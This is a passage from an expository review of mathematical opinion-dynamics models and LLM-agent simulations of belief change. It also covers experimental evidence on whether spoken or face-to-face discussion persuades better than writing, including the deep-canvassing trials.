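xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. DeGroot had in mind a panel of experts pooling their estimates, but the rule also fits the idea that people move towards those they respect, imitate or want to please.

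If Ana, Ben and Cara give one another equal weight, they all move to 0.467 after one round and stay there. Unequal weights usually slow the process but seldom prevent agreement. A group will always reach consensus if any two members both give some weight to the same person. The weights mainly determine where the consensus lies. If Cara listened only to herself, the other two would gradually move to her position of 0.9.

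With averaging, someone who keeps hearing the same opinion ends up sharing it but does not become certain of it, which avoids the problem that Allahverdyan and Galstyan saw in a crude use of Bayes' rule. But averaging makes agreement far too easy. Real communities often stay divided for years, and in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a model in which people split into two camps.

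People may harden their positions over time, giving less and less weight to other people's opinions. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, show that the speed of hardening affects how far opinions move. Suppose Ben listens to Cara, who ignores him, but he gives her opinion less weight in every round. If the weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, he still ends up at her position. If it falls from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, he gets only halfway there.

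### Attachment to a first view

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen assumed that people never entirely let go of the view they started with. Their rule mixes that view with the DeGroot average:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ) × (weighted average of everyone's opinions in round t)

The number gᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how attached person i is to their first view. If all three people have a g of one half, Ana moves to 0.283, Ben to 0.433 and Cara to 0.683. The average is still 0.467, so every later round produces the same three opinions. Ana and Cara remain in disagreement, at half their original distance.

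Stubborn people also have more influence under this rule. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third person ignores everyone else, and the others are slightly attached to their first views. They finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. With the same weights but no attachment to first views, everyone would finish at the third person's 75.

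The rule also implies that a change of mind can fade after the discussion ends. If Ben and Cara left the conversation and Ana gave their weight to herself, she would slip from 0.283 to 0.192 in the next round and eventually return to 0.1. Similarly, the rule predicts that a CMV poster who awarded a delta and then heard no more about the subject would go back to the old view, whereas DeGroot's rule predicts that the poster would keep the new one. Researchers could in principle test these predictions against later posts by the same people.

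### Bounded confidence

Attachment to first views keeps people apart, but it doesn't explain why they gather in distinct groups. Two teams independently developed simple models that produce such groups, Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause in 2000 and Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues at about the same time (Lorenz, 2007, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*). In both models, people consider only opinions within a certain distance of their own. Modellers usually justify this assumption by citing confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits what one already thinks) or the latitudes of social judgment theory.

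In the Hegselmann-Krause version, everyone hears everyone else at once:

xᵢ(t+1) = the plain average of all opinions, including i's own, that are no more than ε away from xᵢ(t)

With a range (ε) of 0.35, Ana and Ben are close enough to influence each other, and both move to 0.25. Cara is 0.5 from Ben and 0.8 from Ana, so she stays at 0.9. She is now further from Ben than before, and the split is permanent.

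In Deffuant's version, people meet in random pairs. If they are within range of each other, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other, where μ is at most one half:

xᵢ → xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ) and xⱼ → xⱼ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

With a range of 0.35, both rules lead to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.9, but with a range of 0.52 their results differ. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, Ben hears both of the others and moves to 0.467, while Ana moves to 0.25 and Cara to 0.65. All three are now within range, and in the next round they agree on 0.456. Under Deffuant's rule with μ at one half, Ben first meets only one of the others. If he meets Ana, they settle at 0.25 and Cara is out of reach. If he meets Cara, they settle at 0.65 and Ana is out of reach. Ben could have brought the group together, but he ends up on the side of whoever he happens to meet first.

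This difference could matter on a forum. Someone who reads a whole thread before replying is more like a person in the first version, and someone who answers challengers one at a time is more like a person in the second.

Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people with random starting opinions. With a range of 0.01, the simulation ended with 38 different opinions; with 0.15 it ended with two, and with 0.25 everyone agreed. Each result came from a single run, but 50 runs at each of 40 ranges from 0.01 to 0.40 showed the same progression from many opinions to two and then one.

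The two camps arise because people near the ends of the scale have neighbours on only one side. They move inwards and bunch together, and the bunches then attract people from the thinly populated areas around them. People just to either side of the centre drift away from it until the gap between the camps is wider than anyone's range. The population divides because people listen only to those they nearly agree with, even though nobody in this model dislikes the other side or moves away from it in response to an argument.

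A few people with narrow ranges can move most of a population. Flache and colleagues show a run with 100 people, including five extremists at each end of the scale who hardly listen to anyone. The moderates have wide ranges and start all over the scale, yet almost all of them end up at the same extreme. They first gather near the centre, then drift by chance out of reach of one group of extremists, and the other group pulls them in.

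Camps in these models can also be fragile. Flache and colleagues describe simulations in which everyone's opinion wavers slightly at random. Sooner or later, some members of separate camps come close enough to influence each other, and the camps merge. If people instead occasionally jump to a completely random opinion, the camps can persist, because anyone who lands near a camp joins it. So a prediction of lasting division depends on an assumption about random changes that isn't part of the psychological theory.

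The rule also simplifies social judgment theory. A message just inside the range has the largest effect and one just outside has none, whereas in Bochner and Insko's sleep experiment, the effect rose and fell more gradually. The basic models also use the same range for every speaker, although in that experiment it seemed wider for the more respected source.

### Repulsion

Bounded confidence can't produce opinions more extreme than those people started with, because it only ever moves them towards one another. Jager and Amblard (2004), in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*, came closer to Sherif's theory by letting people move away from a distant view as well. Chuang and Rogers (2023), in *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, set out their rule for a person i who meets a person j:

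- If the distance between them is less than u (the latitude of acceptance), i moves towards j by μ times the distance.
- If the distance is more than a larger number, r (where the latitude of rejection begins), i moves away from j by μ times the distance.
- If the distance is in between (the latitude of noncommitment), i doesn't move.

Suppose u is 0.35, r is 0.7 and μ is 0.1. Ana and Cara are 0.8 apart, so when they meet, each moves 0.08 away from the other, to 0.02 and 0.98. A second meeting would push them past the ends of the scale, so modellers usually stop them at 0 and 1. Ben stays at 0.4 because Ana's first step left her 0.38 away from him, just too far for either to attract the other, and Cara never gets far enough away to repel him. The final opinions are 0, 0.4 and 1.

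If Ana happens to meet Ben five times before she meets Cara, the outcome is different. Each meeting brings Ana and Ben closer together, and after the fifth Ana is just above 0.2. She is now slightly less than 0.7 from Cara, so Cara no longer repels her. Ana and Ben settle at 0.25, and Cara stays at 0.9, as in the bounded confidence model.

Finally, suppose people start to reject views at a distance of 0.45. Cara now repels Ben as well as Ana, and whatever order they meet in, Ana and Ben end up at 0 and Cara at 1. A narrow latitude of noncommitment therefore makes the population more likely to split between the two extremes, as Jager and Amblard also found in their simulations. Sherif thought that people strongly committed to an issue reject a wider range of positions, so the model implies that polarisation is most likely on the issues people care about most.

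That conclusion depends on the evidence for repulsion, which Chuang and Rogers call mixed. *Polarization on Social Media*, which combines a simulation with an experiment, explains why whether repulsion occurs matters for platform design. A feed that hides opposing views should increase polarisation if those views attract people, and reduce it if they repel people. The researchers recruited people on Facebook and measured their opinions before and after they read arguments from different ideological positions. On the whole, people moved towards the opposing views. This is evidence against treating repulsion as the normal response to disagreement, though it may still occur in hostile exchanges between people who know which side the other is on.

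### Comparing attitude theories in one simulation

So far each theory has had its own model, so a difference in outcomes could come from an incidental choice, such as whether people meet in pairs. Lorenz, Neumann and Schröder (2021), in *Individual attitude change and societal dynamics*, put several theories of attitude change into one model so that they could switch each theory on or off. In such models attitudes usually run from −1 to +1, with zero as neutral. On this scale Ana is at −0.8, Ben at −0.2 and Cara at +0.8.

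Assimilation and contagion (which Chuang and Rogers call reinforcement) can predict opposite changes from the same message. Under assimilation, a listener's attitude changes in proportion to the difference between the message and that attitude. Under contagion, it changes in proportion to the message itself, so any message in favour makes the listener more favourable and any message against makes them less so. Suppose Ana's attitude to the policy is −0.8, she hears Ben's mild opposition of −0.2, and the constant of proportionality is one tenth. Assimilation moves her towards Ben, to −0.74, while contagion moves her further from neutral, to −0.82, because his message is against the policy.

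The other theories change the size of the step:

- **Motivated cognition:** The further a message is from the listener's attitude, the less effect it has. This resembles bounded confidence, but the effect can fade gradually.
- **Polarity:** People with extreme attitudes change less. In the formula that Chuang and Rogers give, the step shrinks by the square of the attitude, so Ana at −0.8 takes only 36% of a full step, while Ben at −0.2 takes 96%.
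- **Source credibility:** A message has more effect if the listener trusts the speaker.

Assimilation and contagion both tended to produce consensus. Under contagion the consensus was extreme, as would be expected when people on the same side keep pushing each other towards a more extreme position. Motivated cognition led to polarisation or to several separate groups. Polarity and source credibility had comparatively little effect on the overall distribution of attitudes.

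Trust can affect who persuades whom without affecting how many camps there are, so the result for source credibility is compatible with the attention Hovland's group paid to it. In DeGroot's model, too, giving Cara more weight moves the consensus towards her, but the group still reaches a consensus. Chuang and Rogers know of no other model of this type that includes credibility as a separate factor, so modellers have mostly left out the variable that the Yale experiments studied most closely.

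The comparison shows which theories would matter for a whole society if they were true, but not which are true, because different rules can lead to the same pattern. For example, bounded confidence, repulsion and motivated cognition can each split a population into two camps. Chuang and Rogers found that most models of this kind had never been checked against any data, and they list no empirical evidence for DeGroot's, Deffuant's or Hegselmann and Krause's models. Flache and colleagues likewise complain that there are many theoretical studies and few empirical ones. They add that a rule that works in one setting may fail in another, so a modeller should give reasons for expecting it to hold there. Researchers have since begun to fit such rules to records from social media.

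### Saying something other than what one thinks

In nearly all of these models, people also say exactly what they think. *A Psychologically-Motivated Model of Opinion Change with Applications to American Politics* (2017) separates a person's true opinion from the one they express. Whoever starts a conversation speaks honestly. The others shift what they say towards the average of what they have heard so far, or away from it if they like to be different. People with strong opinions can shift less from what they really think.

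Suppose Ana speaks first and says 0.1 on the original scale, and the other two each say a number halfway between their own view and the average of what they have heard. Ben, who thinks 0.4, says 0.25. Cara, who thinks 0.9, hears 0.1 and 0.25 and says about 0.54. Ana ends up believing that the group's views are much closer to hers than they are. If Cara had spoken first and Ana second, Ana would have said 0.5.

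Simulations with this rule produced pluralistic ignorance and reproduced two datasets on Americans' political opinions. They also kept a smooth spread of opinions across the whole scale, which the earlier models could not do for long. But the model has more adjustable settings than the earlier ones, so it can fit data more easily. On CMV, where direct replies can't simply agree with the poster, this kind of conformity should be weaker than in ordinary conversation.

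### Beliefs that depend on each other

A single number also leaves out a person's other beliefs. Someone who changes their mind about vaccine safety may have to rethink their trust in doctors or their opinion of a friend who campaigns against vaccines. *Networks of beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) builds on Festinger's idea that conflicts between beliefs are uncomfortable. In its model, each person has a network of beliefs, which include attitudes and values. Each belief has a strength from −1 to +1, and the link between two beliefs is positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict.

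The dissonance between two linked beliefs is the product of the two beliefs and the strength of their link, with the sign reversed. Suppose Ana is fairly sure that vaccines work (+0.8) but inclined to think they are unsafe (−0.4), and the link between these beliefs has a strength of 1. The dissonance is −(1 × 0.8 × −0.4), or 0.32. If she came to think vaccines were safe (+0.4), it would fall to −0.32. It would fall by the same amount if she kept her doubts about safety and decided that vaccines don't work (−0.8). An argument that increases her dissonance therefore doesn't determine how she will reduce it.

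Dalege and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dissonance. Personal dissonance is conflict among a person's own beliefs. Social dissonance is conflict between those beliefs and what the person thinks others believe. External dissonance is a mismatch between what the person thinks others believe and what those others actually believe. A person's impression of others' beliefs depends partly on what the others really believe and partly on the person's own beliefs, so someone may reduce social dissonance by wrongly imagining that a friend agrees.

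Dissonance has an effect only when people attend to it. The model multiplies each kind by an attention setting, and a person is more likely to switch to a belief the more the switch would lower the total. With plenty of attention to personal dissonance, beliefs become consistent and predictable. With none, they change almost at random. (Dalege and colleagues borrow the mathematics from physics, where attention corresponds to low temperature.)

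More attention can also make people more extreme. Two beliefs that support each other produce the least dissonance when both are at the same end of the scale, so thinking hard about them pushes them towards the extremes even without new arguments. In the ELM, by contrast, people who think more should be influenced more by the quality of the arguments. The network model can include outside information as a steady push on a belief, but it doesn't represent the quality of an argument.

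Two surveys in the United States give the theory some support. The first asked 973 people about genetically modified food. The second asked 669 people about genetically modified food, flu vaccination and climate change, and collected the actual beliefs of friends they named. Answers about personal and social dissonance formed two separate but related groups. In the second survey, questions about how important it is to reduce each kind of dissonance formed three groups. People who paid more attention to a kind of dissonance tended to have less of it, as the theory predicts. But surveys like these can't rule out that people find consistency more important because their beliefs already fit together.

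Batzke, Steiglechner and colleagues (2025), in *From cognitive coherence to political polarization*, reached a similar conclusion from different data. They used the European Social Survey to give simulated people political beliefs and differing patterns of how those beliefs relate to one another. The simulated people polarised when they had a strong drive to make their beliefs coherent, especially when what counted as coherent differed from person to person.

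### How shared evidence can drive rational people apart

In both of these models people want their beliefs to fit together, but Freeborn and colleagues argue that divisions would persist even if everybody just followed the evidence. They represent a person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which claims bear on which others, with probabilities attached to each arrow. Evidence about one claim then changes the probability of the others by Bayes' rule.

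Their own result concerns a chain in which some evidence, E, bears on a background claim, M, which in turn bears on the disputed claim, P. Suppose P is that a lower speed limit would save lives in a certain town, M is that drivers there obey limits, and E is a set of speed-camera readings. Dan is 90% sure that drivers obey limits, and Eve is 30% sure. Both think that a lower limit has an 80% chance of saving lives if drivers obey it and a 30% chance if they don't. They also agree that the readings are three times as likely if drivers obey limits than if they don't.

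Before seeing the readings, Dan puts the chance that a lower limit would save lives at 75%, and Eve puts it at 45%. Afterwards, Dan is 96% sure that drivers obey limits and Eve is 56% sure, so their figures for saving lives rise to 78% and 58%. In general, the remaining gap is:

gap on P = [Pr(P if M is true) − Pr(P if M is false)] × gap on M after the evidence

Here that is 0.5 × 0.40, or 20 percentage points. If Eve had started 60% sure that drivers obey limits, she would have ended at 71% on the main question, only 7 points from Dan. So a persuader can reduce disagreement about P by first reducing disagreement about M. Freeborn and colleagues call the reduction proportional, which isn't quite right, since halving the initial gap on M cut the final gap by almost two thirds. They also write that both people agree on the probability of M given the evidence, but then the two people couldn't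 disagree after seeing it. They need to agree instead on the probability of the evidence given M.

In this chain, Dan and Eve both become more confident. The same evidence can push people in opposite directions only if it means different things to them. In the earlier example, where a source was either reliable or got things backwards, a denial lowered the trusting reader's confidence in the claim from 70% to 50% and raised the suspicious reader's to about 84%.

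More denials from the source do not bring the two readers back together, even if each is based on a fresh look at the question and has the same chance of being right as the first. After the second denial, the trusting reader is at 34% and the suspicious one at 91%. No matter how many more follow, the trusting reader never falls below about 21%, and the suspicious one approaches 95%.

The readers can't settle whether the claim is true because two explanations fit the denials equally well. Either the claim is false and the source is reliable, or the claim is true and the source gets things backwards. More denials rule out other explanations but don't change how likely each reader thinks one of these two is relative to the other. The readers do come to agree that the source will probably deny the claim again. This is consistent with the theorems that people who share evidence must eventually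 agree, since those theorems concern predictions of further evidence and not every hidden cause behind it.

Evidence about the source would help. Suppose both readers first check four of its statements on other subjects and find them all correct. A reliable source is right three times as often as one that gets things backwards, so each correct statement triples the odds that the source is reliable. The suspicious reader's odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1. A denial would now lower her confidence in the claim from 70% to 50%, and the trusting reader's to about 44%.

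Freeborn and colleagues think that a challenger who concedes a point or shows empathy can do something similar, by creating shared ground that lets later evidence have an effect. They looked for signs of this in CMV threads. The formal result supports the idea only in part. The order of the evidence doesn't change the final belief of someone who follows Bayes' rule, so the four checked statements would be just as useful after the denial. If conceding before making an argument works better than conceding afterward, the reason must be something the model leaves out, such as readers' tendency to stop reading when a reply begins with an attack.

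The example also shows how to separate rational divergence from the repulsion in Jager and Amblard's model, where people move away from a view because it is too far from their own. In the example, two people with the same opinion read the same message and move in opposite directions because they trust the source differently. An experimenter could therefore hold the distance between opinion and message constant and vary trust in the source.

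### Simulated people run by language models

None of these models process the text of an argument. In most of them, a good argument and a bad one for the same position have the same effect, although the ELM experiments were mainly concerned with the difference between the two. Because LLMs can process and generate text, researchers have begun to use them in place of the update rule. The program gives an LLM a persona and other users' posts, then prompts it to generate the persona's next belief or post.

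*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether familiar patterns of influence emerge among LLM agents without a rule that dictates them. The agents consider a claim's content, its source and the personality they have been given. One such pattern of influence is complex contagion, in which a belief spreads only to people who encounter it from several contacts. In earlier work that the paper cites, LLM agents behaved similarly, changing their beliefs once enough of their neighbours disagreed with them.

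Running an LLM for every member of a large population is expensive. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) combined LLMs with classical update rules to simulate Twitter users during the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements and the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling. For each event they modelled 1,000 real accounts. An LLM played the 300 most influential or active users. Each of these had a profile and a memory of their earlier tweets, and could post, retweet, reply, like or do nothing. The other 700 followed the classical rules. Software converted the LLM's posts into numbers so that the rules could use them.

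In this design the 300 leading users influence the 700 ordinary ones, but never the reverse. The simulation therefore assumes something like Katz and Lazarsfeld's two-step flow and can't test it. Mou and colleagues also used an LLM, GPT-3.5, to help score the attitudes in the real tweets. If the LLMs that score real and simulated posts make similar mistakes, the simulation will look more accurate than it is.

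A more basic objection is that these simulations may reproduce the habits of the LLM rather than those of people. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) provide some of the clearest evidence for this in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, though their aim was to build better debating agents. They gave LLM agents a written list of beliefs, each with a strength from 1 to 5, and told them how open-minded to be. The agents then read an argument against one of their beliefs, taken from a set of 46 ethical dilemmas about professional conduct.

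Agents with instructions to be more open-minded did change their beliefs more often, but the rate depended heavily on the LLM, even with the same instructions and arguments. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini were very reluctant to change, especially at the two lowest levels of open-mindedness, while those running on Phi-4 changed most readily at the higher levels. A sociologist could therefore find a simulated society stubborn or easily led depending on which LLM it ran on. All three LLMs in the study date from 2024, and a newer one might behave differently, so results could also go out of date whenever a developer replaces a model.

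Agents that share an LLM may also agree too readily. Bilgin and colleagues cite research in which discussions among copies of the same LLM reinforced common misconceptions, and in their own debates every agent in a group ran on the same LLM. People in a real group have different histories and make different mistakes. A short persona description may not reproduce that variety, and the resulting consensus could look like social influence when the agents would have given similar answers without any discussion.

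Testing the classical theories on people simulated by LLMs is also difficult because LLMs are trained on text that includes psychology textbooks. If simulated people respond to an expert source as Hovland's students did, the LLM may be reproducing findings about experts and persuasion from its training text. Changing the topic of the experiment wouldn't solve this, because an LLM can apply the general finding to a new case.

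Classical models also contain their makers' assumptions. Nobody observed people averaging opinions within a range of 0.35, for example. But a reader can see that assumption in a single line and change it to see what depends on it, whereas the rule an LLM follows is hidden in billions of numbers. The best check for either kind of model would be to show the same messages to people and to their simulated counterparts, and compare how much each individual changes. A match in the overall distribution of opinions is much weaker evidence, since several different rules can produce it.

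Researchers can also put real people into the simulation. In *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), participants joined an artificial social network whose other users were LLM agents. Those who saw polarised discussions became more sensitive to emotional content and group membership, and they thought the agents were more certain of their positions. The LLM simulates only the other users, so the measured reactions are human. The experimenter can also control how divided the discussion is, which would be hard to do on a real forum.

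## Do people persuade each other better in person than in writing?

In most of the population models, Ben moves just as far towards Cara's opinion whether she speaks to him or he reads her comment. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people the same subject and assigning them at random to talk or to write. Comparing a forum with ordinary conversation can't show whether the assumption is right, because the people, the subjects and the reasons for arguing all differ.

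*Face-to-face versus computer-mediated communication* (Bordia, 1997) reviewed 18 published experiments comparing groups that talked in person with groups that communicated by computer. The computer groups took longer and produced more ideas, and their members contributed more equally. Members also felt less pressure to conform and understood the discussion less well. These differences could make persuasion easier or harder, and Bordia judged the findings on attitude change inconclusive.

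### Disagreeing aloud and on screen

Lipinski-Harten and Tafarodi (2013), in *Attitude moderation*, paired 142 students at the University of Toronto with strangers of the same sex. One to three months earlier, each student had rated a statement, such as that Canadians who don't vote let the country down, at either 3 or 8 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Some pairs discussed their statement in a private room for 20 minutes. Others typed to each other from separate rooms. The table shows how many points, on average, students moved towards the opposite side of the scale after the discussion.

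| | Partners who disagreed | Partners who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| Online chat | 0.76 | 1.25 |

Among the 34 pairs who disagreed, students who met in person moved 0.68 points further than those who typed, or about 0.37 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

In the other column, students who chatted online with someone who agreed with them moved away from their shared view, and moved further than students who chatted with an opponent. One possible reason is that people chosen because their scores were clearly on one side tend to score nearer the middle when asked again, with or without a conversation. Every group had a conversation, so we can't tell how much of the 0.76 came from the opponent's arguments.

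*Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* (Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans, 2026) reports a much larger series of experiments, with 1,576 people. Most of the analysis covers pairs who disagreed on subjects such as legalising drugs and reparations for slavery. The speakers talked by voice link, by video or in person, depending on the experiment. People's attitudes moved further towards their partner's after speaking than after writing, but only by about 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.25. With a difference of that size, a random speaker would have moved further than a random writer about 54% of the time.

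Speaking improved how people felt about the conversation more than it brought their views closer together. Speakers' ratings of mutual understanding were 0.45 standard deviations higher than writers', and their ratings of conflict were 0.23 lower. Speakers also liked their partners more and thought them more competent. The researchers tested accuracy at Arizona State University, where speakers identified their partners' positions more accurately than writers did.

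A difference as small as 0.15 would also explain why earlier research was inconclusive. An experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and Lipinski-Harten and Tafarodi had 68 people in disagreeing pairs in total. Small experiments will usually miss such a difference, and will usually overestimate it when they do detect it. Ilsley found no real difference between computer-based and face-to-face discussion, which is compatible with a small advantage for speech.

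Some researchers have proposed that the medium matters more for women than for men. In 2002 Rosanna Guadagno and Robert Cialdini had students receive arguments from someone of their own sex, either in person or by email. Women agreed less by email than in person, while the medium made little difference to men. Guadagno and Cialdini suggested that women in such encounters care more about forming a relationship, which is harder by email. They titled a 2007 follow-up *Persuade him by email, but see her in person*. That advice doesn't look safe to follow, because Lipinski-Harten and Tafarodi found no reliable sex difference with same-sex pairs of strangers, and Bevis and colleagues found that sex did not significantly alter the effect of the medium on understanding or conflict.

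People also resist persuasion more in online group discussions than in face-to-face ones. In *Computer-mediated communication and persuasion* (Di Blasio and Milani, 2008), 108 students discussed a fictitious reorganisation of the university refectory in groups of three to five, either face to face or by chat. Halfway through, the experimenter introduced information from an influential source that went against the group's prevailing opinion. Fewer students changed their opinion in the chat groups. Di Blasio and Milani suggest that chat makes people more likely to take the ELM's central route and weigh the arguments.

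That is possible, but according to the ELM, closer attention should make a strong message more persuasive. Fewer changes of mind would be evidence of the central route only if the information was unconvincing, or if students in the room were mainly responding to the source's status. Students typing in a chat might also have paid less attention to the new information.

### Asking for a favour

A study of requests found a much larger, 34-fold advantage for meeting in person. In the first experiment in Roghanizad and Bohns's *Ask in Person* (2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers to fill in a personality questionnaire without payment. On average, 7.15 of the ten agreed in person and 0.21 agreed by email. The students had expected about five to agree either way.

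The experiment measured compliance with a request. Someone can fill in a questionnaire while thinking it a waste of time, or because it is awkward to refuse in person. The experiment therefore can't show that an argument is 34 times as persuasive when spoken.

Even as a measure of compliance, the ratio partly reflects how easy it is to ignore an email. In a second experiment, the strangers had already agreed to complete a questionnaire for $1 before they were asked to proofread a document for free. About 5.4 out of seven agreed in person and 2.4 out of seven by email, so the advantage shrank to a little over two to one. Only 44 of the 210 people who received an email completed the paid questionnaire, and the email figure leaves out the rest.

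In the second experiment, strangers trusted the requester more and felt more empathy in person, and the requesters had anticipated neither effect. In later experiments by the same researchers, summarised in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Need a Favor?*, people asking for help underestimated how much better it was to ask in person than through any other channel, and how much better audio and video were than email. Trust matters for persuasion too, but the numbers for favours can't be applied to beliefs.

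### Deep canvassing

The strongest evidence that conversation changes minds outside the laboratory comes from door-to-door canvassing. In December 2014 Miami-Dade County in Florida passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Two LGBT organisations feared a backlash and sent canvassers to talk with voters. The canvassers used a method called deep canvassing, in which the canvasser asks questions, listens and invites the voter to talk about personal experience.

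Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested in-person persuasion with a randomised trial. They invited 68,378 registered voters by post to take an apparently unrelated online survey, then randomly assigned the 1,825 respondents to have a conversation at their door about either transgender people or recycling. Of these, 501 came to the door. People who answer the door may differ from those who don't, so the recycling conversations allowed the researchers to compare people who had answered in both groups.

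The conversation about transgender people lasted around ten minutes. The canvasser first explained that the voter might have to decide whether to keep the law, asked for the voter's views and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Then the canvasser asked the voter about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged the voter to connect that to transgender people's experiences. At the end, the canvasser asked whether and how the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

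On a survey measure called a feeling thermometer, voters who had this conversation felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people than those who had talked about recycling. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The canvassed voters remained more accepting in all four follow-up surveys, the last of which took place three months later. Both Democrats and Republicans became more accepting, and the canvassers succeeded whether or not they were transgender.

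Politeness probably doesn't explain the change. Voters answered the follow-up surveys online, with no canvasser present. The relevant questions were mixed in with dozens of unrelated ones, and nothing showed that the survey was connected to the visit. The voters' answers are therefore better evidence of a lasting private change than a delta is.

The results on the law are less clear. Three days and three weeks after the visits, the two groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they registered their reasoning and then added a definition from the six-week survey onwards. In that survey, the canvassed voters were 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. Support fell in both groups after they watched an advertisement attacking such laws, but the canvassed voters were still 0.40 points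 ahead, and 0.30 ahead at three months. The last two differences are significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance.

Only about 3% of the voters invited took the first survey, so the participants may not be typical. But the trial has done much to restore confidence in the method. Michael LaCour and Donald Green had published a study in *Science* of canvassing by one of the same organisations, but the journal retracted it in 2015 after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague exposed irregularities in its data.

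Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that the Miami trial couldn't show which part of the conversation mattered. They emphasised taking another person's perspective, but the canvassers also gave information, asked for reasons and listened. In 2020 they reported three more trials, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, face-to-face conversations that used only arguments had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, attitudes became slightly less hostile, by 0.08 standard deviations, for at least four months. Broockman later said, in an article excerpted on downes.ca, that these conversations succeed by doing the opposite of condemning people who disagree. The comparison doesn't show how much the stories and the lack of judgement each contributed, because the canvassers used them together.

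So being face to face is not enough by itself, because the canvassers who only argued were standing on the same doorsteps. Broockman and Kalla also didn't have anyone conduct the same conversation in writing. Their trials show that a certain kind of conversation can change attitudes, but not that it has to be spoken. (Canvassers' record in such trials made them a natural opponent for AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), though they had to compete in text.)

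### What writing takes away

Bevis and colleagues tried to separate the sound of a conversation from its words. They had 971 new people read or listen to spoken and written conversations from one of their experiments. Readers perceived 0.41 standard deviations more understanding in the spoken conversations than in the written ones. They couldn't hear anyone's voice, so the speakers must have used different words. Hearing a spoken conversation instead of reading it raised perceived understanding by another 0.28 and lowered perceived conflict by 0.38.

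Speakers expressed agreement more often than writers, marked more of what they said as opinion and used fewer negative emotional words, all of which should help. They also said more, averaging 616 words per person against 190 for writers, but the researchers found that word count did not explain the benefits of speaking. In the Toronto study, where students spoke nearly five times as many words as they typed, the amount a partner said was also unrelated to how much people changed their views. However, a sample that small could miss a modest relationship.

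Seeing the other person's face seems to matter less than hearing their voice. People who talked over video reported slightly less understanding than people who used only their voices, and about as much conflict. Poor video quality might explain this. But in Bevis and colleagues' field experiment on three campuses, some participants wrote to each other while sitting in the same room, where they could see each other. Those who disagreed still reported less understanding and more conflict than pairs who spoke.

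Lipinski-Harten and Tafarodi suggest instead that text makes people concentrate on their own thoughts and neglect their partner's. Sassenberg, Boos and Rabung had already proposed this and tested it in two experiments in *Attitude change in face-to-face and computer-mediated communication* (2005). Their hypothesis was that typing raises private self-awareness, meaning attention to one's own perceptions and thoughts, and so reduces attitude change. The first experiment gave this some support. In the second, people influenced each other more face to face than by computer only if they were already inclined to be self-aware.

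If that is right, an experiment's result will depend partly on who takes part. The theory also applies only to people who think of themselves as individuals during the discussion. Sassenberg and colleagues distinguish this from influence through group norms, which operates when people think of themselves as group members. Persuasion might therefore work differently in a thread where everyone argues as a party supporter.

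Writing also seems to weaken the pressure to go along with others, as Bordia's review found. *How does qualitative data collection modality affect disclosure of sensitive information* compares focus groups that discussed abortion, with six groups in each format. Somebody dissented in one of the in-person groups, three of the video groups, five of the text chats and five of the discussion boards. This was a quasi-experiment with few groups, and the text groups had somewhat more members who might dissent, but the contrast is large. Some people who seem to agree in person may therefore be keeping quiet about their doubts, and an experimenter could mistake their silence for persuasion.

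Boucher, Hancock and Dunham (2008), in *Interpersonal Sensitivity in Computer-Mediated and Face-to-Face Conversations*, found that dominant and subordinate roles could still develop between partners in a text chat, and that chatting by text did not much reduce how accurately people judged each other.

### What writing adds

Bevis and colleagues asked people whether they would rather write or speak when they expected disagreement, and 84% chose writing, perhaps because writers have time to think and can delete an insult before anyone sees it. They also expected speaking to be less constructive than it turned out to be. In the experiments, writers used less conciliatory language than speakers, even though they could edit their words. Conciliatory language was more closely linked to good outcomes in writing than in speech, which suggests that writers have more to gain from it.

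It is still unclear whether extra time to think helps. One of the experiments compared immediate with delayed exchanges and found no significant difference in understanding or conflict, but it was too small to detect any but a very large change in speech's advantage over writing. A CMV poster can also spend hours looking up a challenger's claims, which few laboratory studies allow. In a factual dispute, that might help writing persuade as well as speech does.

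Anonymity is hard to separate from everything else that changes with the medium. Lipinski-Harten and Tafarodi asked all participants to withhold their names, even the students who met in person, so knowing names can't explain the difference they found. In the first of the experiments on favours, the requesters wrote from their own university email accounts and almost everyone ignored or refused them, so a name on a message evidently doesn't create the trust that comes with meeting someone. Anonymity may make it easier both to disagree and to back down, and a comparison of speech with text can't show which effect is larger.

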